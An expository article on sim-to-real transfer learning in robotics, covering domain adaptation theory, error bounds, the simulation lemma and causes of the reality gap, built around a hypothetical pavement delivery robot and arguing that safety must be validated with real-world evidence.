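# Transfer Learning from Simulation to Real Systems, and Why Safety Still Has to Be Validated in the Real World

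## What transfer from simulation to reality means, and how it differs from validation

Transfer learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers use data or a model from one setting to improve learning in another. The first setting is called the source domain, and the second, where the system has to work, is the target domain. In robotics and automated driving, the source is usually a simulator, where a robot can crash a thousand times an hour without hurting anyone, and the target is a real street, warehouse or hospital corridor. Engineers mostly transfer a policy, which is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to its actions.

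The term "transfer learning" comes from psychology, where researchers were writing about "transfer of learning" early in the twentieth century. Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010) traces the motivation for it in machine learning to a 1995 workshop on methods that keep and reuse what they have learned.

Suppose a company wants a suitcase-sized wheeled robot to carry parcels along city pavements at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The robot has a camera and a depth sensor. The engineers train its policy in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, here with points for each delivery and a heavy penalty for each collision. The city's main condition for licensing the robot is that it must stop at least half a metre short of any pedestrian who steps into its path. The robot and the numbers given for it below are imaginary,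 but the difficulties it runs into are common.

### Domains, tasks and the three kinds of transfer

Pan and Yang define a domain as a feature space, which is the possible kinds of input, together with a probability distribution P(X) over those inputs. A task consists of a set of possible answers Y and the relation P(Y|X) between inputs and correct answers. For the delivery robot, X is everything the camera and depth sensor can deliver, P(X) is how often each view turns up, and Y is the set of driving commands. In the simulator the robot sees crisp images of tidy pavements, while on the street it sees low sun, drizzle and dog leads. Transfer learning covers every case in which the source and target differ in domain, task or both, and the aim is a better predictor for the target.

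In inductive transfer, the task changes, and learning the new task requires at least some labelled examples from the target. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who has a spam filter and now wants to detect hoaxes in the same mailbox.

In transductive transfer, the task stays the same and the domain changes. Labels are plentiful in the source and absent in the target, though some unlabelled target data must be available. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new MRI scanner. Radiologists have annotated thousands of images from older machines, and the software has to find the same tissues in the new machine's images, which look different. Most of what researchers call domain adaptation is transductive transfer in which the source and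 target have the same kind of input but different distributions.

Unsupervised transfer uses no labels in either the source or the target data. The target task is then something like clustering. For example, a system might sort a few hundred unlabelled photographs into groups using visual features learned from a much larger unlabelled collection.

Researchers define these names differently. Redko and colleagues use "unsupervised" for any case in which both the domain and the task change, such as going from spam in a mailbox to hoaxes on web pages, whether or not anyone has labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) classifies transfer by where the labels are. It is transductive if only the source has labels, inductive if the target has them, and unsupervised if neither does. So if the company films 200 real encounters and marks the right action in each, its project changes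 from transductive to inductive under the 2019 survey's scheme, but its category stays the same under Redko and colleagues' scheme.

Simulation-to-reality transfer is closest to the transductive kind, since the robot has to do the same job in both places, but it fits that category only loosely. Pan and Yang restrict their survey to classification, regression and clustering, leaving out reinforcement learning, and a policy differs from a classifier in that its outputs affect its later inputs. A robot that brakes late is closer to the pedestrian in the next frame, whereas a filter that misjudges one email doesn't change the next email. The task is also only partly the same. The robot has to brake earlier on wet paving, so the same camera image can call for different commands in the simulator and on the street. Under the definition above, which includes P(Y|X) in the task, that is a change of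 task. "Domain adaptation" therefore describes the robot's pedestrian detector fairly well but its whole policy rather poorly.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in the two environments.

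They describe the robot and its surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s* (positions, speeds, the grip of the pavement). The robot receives an observation of it through its sensors and keeps a belief *b*, a probability distribution over what the state might be. The policy π picks an action *a* on the strength of that belief, the world moves to a new state, and the robot collects a reward *R*. A simulator replaces the real transition rule *T*, which fixes what happens next, and the real observation rule *O*, which fixes what the sensors register. The reality gap has a component for each:

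$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

*D* is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the subscript *r* marks the real environment. In words, we start the simulated and real robots in the same real-world situation, apply the brakes, compare where they end up, and average over situations. Both averages are over real states, so nobody can compute them with the simulator alone.

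The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. Its expected return in an environment $\mathcal{M}$ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones weighted down by a discount factor γ, and the gap is the absolute difference between the simulated return and the real one:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,\pi(b_t))\right], \qquad G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|$$

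A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap. Suppose the simulated delivery robot decelerates at 3 m/s², while the real one, on wet leaves, manages 1.5 m/s². From a speed of 1.5 m/s, the stopping distance v²/2a is about 0.38 metres in the simulator and 0.75 metres on the leaves, so the simulator is wrong by a factor of two. But if the policy brakes whenever a pedestrian is within two metres, the robot stops roughly 1.6 metres short in simulation and 1.25 metres short in reality, meeting the half-metre requirement both times. A policy that has learned to brake later, at 0.9 metres, stops 0.52 metres short in the simulator and passes, but stops only 0.15 metres short on the street and fails, even though the error in the physics is the same.

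This is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact replica of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. The policy has to tolerate the differences between simulation and reality, and engineers can train it to do so, for example by randomly varying the simulator's friction, lighting and delays. The survey also covers experiments with controllers that plan ahead using a model of the robot's dynamics. Models that were accurate near high-reward behaviour worked better than models that were equally accurate everywhere. Tuning the physical parameters for good control also worked better than planning with their most probable values, so some inaccuracy can make a simulator a better training tool.

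The performance gap is too crude a measure to support a safety claim. Its absolute value doesn't show whether the simulator overestimated or underestimated the robot's performance. Aljalbout and colleagues write the aim of transfer as minimising this gap, but a robot that never leaves the depot would have no gap, so good performance has to be required as well. Averaging is a worse problem because it can hide rare failures. Suppose each encounter with a pedestrian scores 1 if the robot stops in time and 0 if it hits someone, and the robot hits no one in simulation but one person in 10,000 encounters in reality. The gap in average score is only 0.0001, which roboticists would consider excellent transfer. Yet a hundred such robots, each with a hundred encounters a day, would hit about one person a day.

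### Producing a policy and producing evidence

Simulation is used in transfer to help produce a policy, and in validation to provide some of the evidence about that policy. Validation means gathering evidence that a system meets its requirements in its intended conditions of use. For transfer, the simulator only has to help produce a robot that works. When it is used for validation, findings about the policy in simulation have to match what would be found in the real world.

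Suppose the company's robot completes 500 deliveries on the street without trouble. By the usual standards of robotics, the transfer has succeeded. In 40 of those deliveries, an adult stepped into the robot's path in daylight, and the robot stopped each time. This is real but limited evidence that it stops for pedestrians, and it doesn't cover children, darkness or wheelchairs. The company would also like to count the million simulated encounters in which the robot never touched anyone, but it can do so only if the simulator registers a collision in the cases where one would happen on the street. The 500 deliveries provide little evidence of that, because the late-braking policy described above would also have delivered parcels without trouble until the leaves fell.

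Test results from a simulator are less trustworthy when the robot was also trained in it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors. They also note that simulators typically represent people as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, training will favour a robot that creeps forward until they do. The robot will then pass every test in the same simulator because the pedestrians still step aside, but on a real street it may meet someone who is reading a phone and does not move.

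Randomly varying the simulator helps with training, but it does not fix this problem. It also adds another, because a pass rate over randomised pavements depends on the mix of pavements the engineers chose. If one in five simulated pavements is icy but only one in two hundred real pavements is, the simulated pass rate is not an estimate of the real one, even if the physics is perfect on every pavement.

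*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error in testing. False confidence occurs when a real failure does not appear in simulation, and a false alarm occurs when a simulated failure does not appear in reality. The creeping robot is a case of false confidence. A simulator with unrealistically slippery pavements would give false alarms, and engineers would spend weeks on defects the robot does not have. Yet those pavements might be excellent for training, since they push the policy towards early braking.

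Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing a discrepancy between simulation and reality, or adding real-world content to the simulation, does not by itself establish that simulated and physical test verdicts agree. The company could replace its cartoonish graphics with photorealistic ones and shrink the perception gap considerably, but the simulated pedestrians would still step aside.

Roboticists also treat transfer and validation as separate jobs. In the six-step recipe for transfer in Aljalbout and colleagues' survey, engineers design a simulation, reduce its gap with reality, choose training methods that tolerate the remaining gap, and train the policy. Then they evaluate the policy in the real environment, adjust the simulator and retrain. The survey separately discusses using simulation to evaluate policies, which it lists among the open problems. It describes how to make a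 policy's performance in simulation match its performance in reality as an unanswered question.

A safety argument cannot rely on road tests alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can require new evidence, and road tests expose bystanders to the failures testers are looking for. Simulation therefore has to supply some of the evidence, and the hard part is deciding which claims it can support.

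### What the existing surveys cover

The general surveys of transfer learning focus on methods. Pan and Yang group these by what they transfer: reweighted source examples, shared features, shared model parameters, or relations between data points. They judge the methods by average performance on the target. In one comparison they report, adaptation cut the average error of indoor WiFi positioning from 6.52 metres to 2.37. In another, a method meant to adapt a product-review classifier from kitchenware to books lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 66.1%. Engineers can use such measures to decide whether a method is worth trying, but not to identify the errors that would injure someone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* covers more recent methods. Kouw and Loog focus more on when a classifier can generalise to a new domain, and they concluded in 2018 that many open questions remained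 before these methods could be put to practical use.

Two surveys deal more directly with guarantees. Redko and colleagues collect mathematical bounds on the error in the target domain, most of which contain a term that cannot be estimated. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty approaches to negative transfer, the problem that source data can make the target result worse. It measures the harm as the target error with source data minus the target error without it, which cannot be computed when the target has no labels. The survey uses "secure transfer" to mean a guarantee that the result is no worse than without transfer, which does not establish that the system is safe. A delivery robot that hits one pedestrian in 1,000 would meet this standard if the same robot without simulator training hit one in 900.

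Physical systems have their own surveys, which divide roughly into those on transfer and those on validation. Aljalbout and colleagues cover the causes of the reality gap, methods for reducing or tolerating it, and metrics. They caution that two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness and that some of their failures may be critical, but their recipe doesn't specify how many real trials to run or what threshold to meet before release. Work on automated driving covers safety evidence in the most depth. Earlier surveys in that field cover testing techniques, traffic scenario generation, the testing of learned components, and simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues map 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in testing, and they separately record the real-world information used to build each method and the information used to check it. They excluded papers that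 only train or improve a driving system without addressing the gap.

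## What theory can guarantee about the target domain

A company with a million labelled simulator images and some unlabelled street footage would like to know how well its robot will perform before paying for street trials. Learning theorists have worked out fairly exactly what guarantees those two datasets can support. The results are clearest for classifiers, such as the robot's pedestrian detector, which labels each image "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The results for a whole driving policy come from reinforcement learning and take a different form.

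### A bound on target error

The best-known guarantee is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a class H of models, for instance every setting of the weights in the detector's neural network. Write $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ for the share of source and target inputs that a model h gets wrong. Given m unlabelled samples from each domain, every h in H satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

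$$e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} \;+\; 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}} \;+\; \lambda$$

The source error is the easy part, since the simulator supplies the right label with every image.

The second term measures how different the inputs look in the two domains, counting only differences that could matter to models in the class. Take two detectors from H and collect all the images on which they disagree. Perhaps 3% of simulated images and 10% of street images fall into that collection, a difference of 7 percentage points. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of detectors, so it runs from 0 to 2:

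$$d_{H\Delta H} = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|$$

The hat in the bound marks an estimate from samples. Ben-David and colleagues first derive a bound from total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They then drop this measure because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it includes differences that no model in the class could respond to.

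The square-root term allows for unlucky samples. Here d is the VC dimension of H, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible combination. For a very simple class with d = 10, a million unlabelled images from each domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.07. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take roughly 900 billion images per domain, and more for neural networks, whose VC dimensions are far above 10.

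The last term, the joint error λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can reach. A low λ means some detector in H works well both in the simulator and on the street, whether or not training finds it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h* be the model that reaches the joint error, and write $e(h,h^*)$ for the share of inputs on which h and h* disagree. If h is wrong about a street image, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree, so $e_T(h) \le e_T(h^*) + e_T(h,h^*)$. By the definition of the divergence, the two models disagree on the street at most half the divergence more often than in the simulator. And they can disagree about a simulated image only if at least one of them is wrong, so $e_S(h,h^*) \le e_S(h) + e_S(h^*)$. Putting these together gives

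$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} + e_S(h^*) + e_T(h^*)$$

and the last two terms add up to λ. The sampling term comes in when an estimate replaces the true divergence.

To estimate the divergence, engineers train a second classifier to tell simulated images from street images. If the best such classifier is wrong a fraction q of the time on an equal mix of the two, the divergence is 2(1 − 2q). (Strictly, the classifier has to come from the class of disagreement sets described above, and the formula assumes that this class contains the opposite of each of its members.) At q = 50%, the classifier does no better than guessing and the divergence is 0. At q = 0, the divergence is 2 and the bound permits an error of 100%. Even at q = 45%, the divergence adds 10 percentage points to the bound. For it to add only 0.0001, q would have to be 49.995%.

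Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes of classifiers, so engineers must use the best one they can train. A poor classifier makes the domains look more alike than they are, so a safety claim that relies on it errs toward optimism.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence, but estimating λ requires labels (Feng and Tian, 2024, *Lecture 2*, part of a short course on the statistics of transfer learning). This is because part of λ is an error rate on street images, and nobody can count errors without knowing the right answers.

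Engineers can argue that λ is small. People recognise pedestrians in both simulated and real images, so a model class rich enough to imitate human vision probably contains a detector with low error on both. This argument is sensible, but it is based on knowledge of the task, and nobody has confirmed it by measuring λ in the data. It is much weaker for braking on wet leaves, where even a person can't always tell the right braking command from the image.

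### Domains that look alike and disagree

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which everything a company can measure looks excellent, but the model is almost always wrong in the target domain.

Suppose 2n points are evenly spaced along a line, alternating between the target and source domains and starting with a target point. The correct label is 0 for every source point and 1 for every target point. Each model is a threshold that assigns 1 to points left of a cut and 0 to points right of it. Each domain is easy by itself, because a cut at the far left labels every source point correctly and a cut at the far right labels every target point correctly.

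Two thresholds give different labels only to points between their cuts. Because the points alternate between domains, any such stretch of the line holds at most one more point from one domain than from the other. The share of each domain's points that falls in the stretch therefore differs by at most 1/n, and the divergence, which is twice the largest such difference, is 2/n.

We can find λ by counting the mistakes each cut makes. A cut misclassifies the source points to its left and the target points to its right. A cut just after the first target point classifies every source point correctly but misclassifies the other n − 1 target points. No other cut does better, so λ = 1 − 1/n.

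A learner that fits the source labels will choose a cut with no source errors, which has to lie before the first source point. Only one target point lies that far to the left. The model is therefore wrong on at least 1 − 1/n of the target. (The paper expresses these quantities through the spacing of the points and prints slightly different values. The ones here come from a direct count.)

With n = 100, the source error is zero and the divergence is 0.02. The best permitted domain classifier is wrong 49.5% of the time, so the domains look almost identical. Yet the model is wrong on at least 99% of target points. The bound still holds, because its terms, leaving out sampling, add up to 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. The 0.99 is λ, which the company cannot observe.

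The example also satisfies covariate shift, the common assumption that inputs are distributed differently in the two domains while the correct answer for each input stays the same. No point belongs to both domains, so no point has two different labels. Similarly, in the delivery robot's simulator, small low shapes drifting across the depth image might always be blown litter, and the right command is to drive on. On the street, almost identical shapes might be toddlers and dogs. The real and simulated shapes differ in some detail, so covariate shift holds, but no detector in the class can use that detail.

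Choosing a richer class of models doesn't make the bound useful. If H contained every possible function, some model would label all 200 points correctly and λ would be zero. But a domain classifier could then separate the domains perfectly, so the divergence would be 2 and the bound would again permit an error of 100%.

### Which assumptions are enough

A learner that also trains on unlabelled target data might do better than one that only fits the source labels. In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues show that no learning algorithm can guarantee success without assumptions about how the source and target are related. They consider three assumptions (covariate shift, small divergence and small λ) and determine which pairs guarantee that a learner with enough data comes close to the best model in H on the target.

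| Assumptions | Is success guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, even for a learner that only minimises source error |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

Both negative results apply to every learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, regardless of how much of each it has. For any such learner, some labelling of the target satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The theorems require only mild conditions on H. The small-divergence result holds for any class with finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs.

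The proof for small divergence uses the alternating points again, with two possible streets. Every target point has the label 1 on one street and 0 on the other. The simulator data and unlabelled footage are the same for both, so the learner cannot tell the streets apart. Any prediction that is right for one street is wrong for the other, so the model's error rates on the two streets add up to 100%, and at least one must be 50% or more.

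For small λ, the construction puts the whole target in a region that makes up only a tiny part of the source, as if a robot trained almost entirely in daylight had to work only at night. Mistakes in that region barely change the source error, so some model does well in both domains however the target is labeled, but the source data are not enough to identify it.

Assuming covariate shift therefore cannot replace either of the other assumptions, and it is redundant when both of them hold. This is a difficulty for methods that reweight simulated examples to resemble street inputs, since they usually rely on covariate shift.

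A newer approach, testable learning with distribution shift, lets the learner reject the target after comparing its unlabelled data with the training data. If the learner accepts, it outputs a classifier and a proof that the target error is nearly optimal (*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, 2025). *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts this with a finer-grained model in which the learner abstains on single inputs. For the company, rejecting the whole target would mean keeping the robot out of a city, and abstaining on one input would mean that the robot stops and calls an operator.

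Both options are useful, but neither removes λ. In the 2025 paper, the standard goal in domain adaptation is an error of opt + λ, where opt is the lowest error of any model in the class. In the example with 100 points per domain, λ is 0.99, so a learner could accept the target, return a model that is wrong 99% of the time, and still meet that goal.

### What target labels add

In that example, the source-trained model is wrong on at least 99 of the 100 target points, so a single labelled target point, chosen at random, exposes the failure with a probability of at least 99%. Detecting a gross mismatch takes very few real labels, but detecting a small one takes more.

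Feng and Tian work through the case of a few target labels and many source labels. The learner minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, with weight α on the target:

$$\alpha\,\hat e_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat e_S(h)$$

With $n_T$ target labels, the learner can also estimate λ and the divergence to within about $\sqrt{d/n_T}$ if the source sample is larger. If the sum of these estimates is below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n_T}$, the learner pools all the data. Otherwise it ignores the simulator data (α = 1). Up to constants, the result is never worse than training on target labels alone, so the rule protects against negative transfer.

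For d = 10 and 1,000 labelled street images, $\sqrt{d/n_T}$ is 0.1. Leaving constants aside, the company could detect a disagreement of ten percentage points between simulator and street, but not one of a single point. Estimating λ to within 0.0001 would take roughly a billion labels. Measuring the error of one finished detector takes far fewer, because the calculation doesn't depend on the complexity of the class, so street labels are more useful for testing a fixed model than for estimating λ.

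Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, a paper they revised in October 2026, ask when source and target labels together are worth more than the better of the two sets. They start from what they call the weak modulus of transfer:

$$\delta(\epsilon) = \sup\{\mathcal{E}_T(h) : h\in H,\ \mathcal{E}_S(h)\le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is excess error, the amount by which a model's error exceeds the lowest in the class. The modulus is the largest excess error on the street among all models whose error in the simulator is within ε of the lowest. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the HΔH-divergence and many other established distances between domains only give upper bounds on the modulus.

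Let $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the excess errors that a learner can reach on the source and target domains, respectively, using only labels from the same domain. In classification, these errors typically shrink like one over the square root of the number of labels, or faster. The best guarantee that can be stated in terms of the weak modulus is the smaller of $\epsilon_T$ and $\delta(\epsilon_S)$, which the learner could get by using only the more useful of its two data sets.

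The strong modulus, $\delta(\epsilon_T,\epsilon_S)$, is roughly the worst target error among models that are nearly optimal in both domains, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the simulator draws a soft dark patch under every pedestrian. A detector that relies on human shapes and one that relies on dark patches then score equally well in simulation. Four hundred labelled street images are enough to measure an error rate to within about 5 percentage points, which rules out the patch detector if it misses a third of real pedestrians. The million simulated images can then refine the shape detector to about a tenth of a percentage point, provided its error rates in the two domains rise and fall together.

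Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that such gains are impossible when both the loss function and the model class are convex, as in linear regression. Problems with misleading features, like the dark patches, can allow them. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that two common procedures can fall short of even the weaker guarantee: training on the merged data sets, and training a model on each data set and using target data to choose between the two. Their own procedures, which keep every model still consistent with the data, achieve the better rate without advance knowledge of how the domains are related. They describe these procedures as mostly of theoretical interest so far.

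### From single decisions to driving

A driving policy makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and one error can lead to another. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions over the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. The state here has to include sensor readings, or a simulator with perfect physics but unrealistic images would count as accurate.

Now run the simulated robot and the real one side by side from the same starting state with the same policy. We can couple their chance events so that, at each step, both robots move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. After H steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^H$, and this is never less than 1 − Hε. While they are together, either both have hit someone or neither has. Therefore

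$$\left|\Pr_{\text{sim}}[\text{failure within } H] - \Pr_{\text{real}}[\text{failure within } H]\right| \;\le\; 1-(1-\epsilon)^H \;\le\; H\epsilon$$

If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a minute of driving is 600 steps. Even for a remarkably good simulator with ε = 0.0001, the bound allows a difference of 6 percentage points, so a policy with no collisions in simulation could collide with someone in up to 6% of real minutes. Reducing the difference to one in a million would require an ε of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

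The bound is only slightly pessimistic when the simulator omits a hazard, which is an ordinary kind of error. Suppose the real robot's brakes fail with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, every brake failure ends in a collision, and the simulator leaves out brake failures. The real collision rate is then 5.8% per minute, and the simulated rate is zero. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that their own bound cannot be improved, using essentially this construction, with two states and a small chance of moving from one to the other.

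Checking such a small ε by observation also takes a lot of driving. A fault with a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per step occurs about once in 600 million steps, or 694 days of non-stop driving, which is about as often as a collision occurs at a rate of one per million minutes. So unless the company had other grounds for trusting the simulator, such as bench tests of the brakes, showing that it was accurate enough would take about as much real driving as measuring the collision rate directly.

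Most work in reinforcement learning uses a related result called the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It concerns the expected discounted return V instead of the probability of failure. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the simulator gets right, the modern form is

$$\left|V_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - V_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

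The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. A longer horizon gives the two robots more chances to diverge, and each divergence can eliminate all the remaining reward. The failure bound has only one factor of H because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The two bounds agree once we put them on the same scale. With γ = 1 − 1/600 and ε = 0.0001, the lemma allows an error of about 36 in a return that cannot exceed 600, which is again 6%.

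Lobel and Parr found that the lemma becomes very loose for larger errors, because its usual proof lets the two robots diverge again after they have already diverged. At ε = 0.01, it allows an error of nearly 3,600 in a return that cannot exceed 600. Their version lowers this to 514. This is a mathematical improvement, but a guarantee that allows an error of 86% of the maximum return is useless to a safety engineer. Their bound is exactly tight, so better analysis of the same assumption cannot lower it.

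Progress then has to come from different assumptions or better simulators. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws this conclusion and changes the simulator's training objective. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the lemma that replaces the worst one-step error with the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so a poor simulation of motorways no longer weakens the guarantee for a robot that stays on pavements. Calculating this average still requires real transitions to compare with the simulated ones.

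The argument about two indistinguishable streets also applies to policies. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) describes a simulator in which, at the last step that matters, each of the two available actions leads to either of two outcomes with probability one half. Two possible real systems differ in which action is slightly more likely to lead to a given outcome. Both are equally close to the simulator, so no amount of simulated experience can show which one the robot will face.

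*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) treats the real environment as an unknown setting that the robot estimates from $N_{real}$ real samples. If training kept the expected cost of unsafe behaviour below a threshold, the deployed policy's expected cost exceeds that threshold by at most a constant times the remaining estimation error. The guarantee assumes that some setting in the model describes the real environment, so it would not cover brake failures that the model omits.

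*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) adds that the direction of the simulator's error matters. The error increases the amount of real data needed only when the simulator understates the cost. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1.0, the simulator predicts 0.4, and the true value is 0.9. The company believes it has a margin of 0.6, but the true margin is 0.1, which takes more real data to confirm. A simulator that overstates the cost may still waste engineers' time.

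### Why average error says little about rare harm

Nearly all of these guarantees concern averages (the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, or an expected return or cost), so they can hide rare failures just as the performance gap can. If one street image in 1,000 shows a child at dusk, a classifier could miss every one of those children and still have a target error below 1%, which would be a far stronger guarantee than any computed above.

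In general, the error rate within a group can be as high as the overall error divided by the group's share of the inputs. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% for children at dusk using only the overall figure, the company would need a bound of 0.00001. It could apply the bound to that group separately, but then it would need samples of children at dusk from both domains, and the group would have its own λ.

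Counting errors also ignores severity, since a missed child counts the same as a missed litter bin. Engineers can give collisions a higher cost, but the bounds on expected cost scale with the largest possible cost. If a serious collision counts 1,000 times as much as a scrape, the bound allows a gap between simulated and real expected cost that is 1,000 times larger. An expected cost of 0.01 per trip could also mean either one scrape in every 100 trips or one serious collision in every 100,000, which a regulator would judge differently.

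The finite-horizon bound is an exception because it limits the probability of a specific bad event. But it adds a fixed margin to that probability, and if the acceptable collision rate is one in a million, a margin of 6 percentage points is far too wide because it is 60,000 times that rate.

### Adaptation often works anyway

These results describe worst cases, and robots trained in simulation do work. Ben-David and colleagues grant in their impossibility paper that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of concepts and techniques, reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely transfer to real legged robots without further training. It describes handling objects as harder. Simulators model touch, soft materials and camera images imperfectly, so engineers usually add some real-world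 data.

All of this is consistent with the theorems, which show that every learner fails on some target but not how often engineers meet such targets. Total variation can also be large when the physical difference is small. If the real robot always stops one millimetre further on than the simulated one, the total variation between the two outcomes is 1, the largest possible, so the finite-horizon bound permits any difference in collision rate, even though a millimetre almost never affects whether somebody gets hurt. Years of successful transfer are good evidence that the real differences for walking robots are mostly harmless in this way, and a good reason to try the same methods on a delivery robot.

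One could build that experience into the theory by assuming more about how the domains are related. Wang (2018), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Transfer Learning*, observes that getting tight bounds in this field means accepting restrictive assumptions. A tighter bound is only as reliable as the evidence for its assumptions, and for a particular robot on particular streets, some of that evidence has to come from real observations.

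Past successes also don't establish that a policy will transfer to this robot on these pavements. The engineers who report that walking policies transfer learned this by testing them on real robots, and they usually measured whether the robot walked. A fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would hardly affect that result. Another 2026 survey with the same main title, *Physical AI*, concludes that transfer has to be tested directly, and that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee success in untested environments.

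## Calibrating and randomising the simulator

To train a policy only in simulation, engineers first list the ways the simulator differs from the real system. They measure what they can, randomise what they can't measure precisely, and then train the policy. If the policy then works on the real robot without training on real data, roboticists call the transfer zero-shot. No theorem guarantees this for every robot, so the result depends on how well the engineers know the robot they are using.

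Some differences are easier to avoid than to model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth images usually have a smaller reality gap than colour images, which are hard to render realistically, and that slow robots are less sensitive to errors in the physics. The delivery robot needs 0.38 metres more to stop on wet leaves than on dry paving at 1.5 m/s, but only 0.17 metres more at 1 m/s.

### Where the simulator and the robot differ

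Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

Contact is one of the main problems in simulating dynamics. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. To keep the simulator fast, its developers replace these effects with simple points of contact, springs and dampers. A gripper that held a cup securely in simulation may let it slip in the real kitchen.

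The survey also includes the battery in the dynamics. The torque a motor can deliver depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. Few simulators model this, so a policy can command a movement that the real motors are too weak to make. The delivery robot might climb a steep kerb ramp easily in the morning and stall on it in the evening.

In perception, a common mistake is to model sensor noise as independent random errors of a fixed size. A real depth sensor gets less reliable with distance, loses whole patches of data at the edges of objects, and often repeats the same error from one frame to the next. A policy can learn to average out independent errors over a few frames, but averaging doesn't help if, for example, a pedestrian's legs are missing from every frame.

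Actuation covers the motors and their low-level controllers. Many simulators apply the commanded torque instantly and in full, while real motors lag, gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware often contains filters that customers can't inspect. The real robot's movements then come out jerky, late or unstable, especially at speed. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the mix of electrical, mechanical and control effects in a motor's behaviour, which no single idealised model captures well.

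The last group, system design, includes communication. Messages inside a simulator arrive instantly, but on a robot they can be late or lost. Suppose the robot brakes 0.1 seconds after the camera takes an image. It travels 0.15 metres in that time, so the late-braking policy described earlier, which stops 0.52 metres short of the pedestrian in simulation, stops only 0.37 metres short on dry paving. The policy then fails the city's test even if the simulated friction is exactly right.

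### How training finds the errors

These errors would be less troublesome if they had nothing to do with the policy. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest in the simulator, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because a simulator error favours it:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

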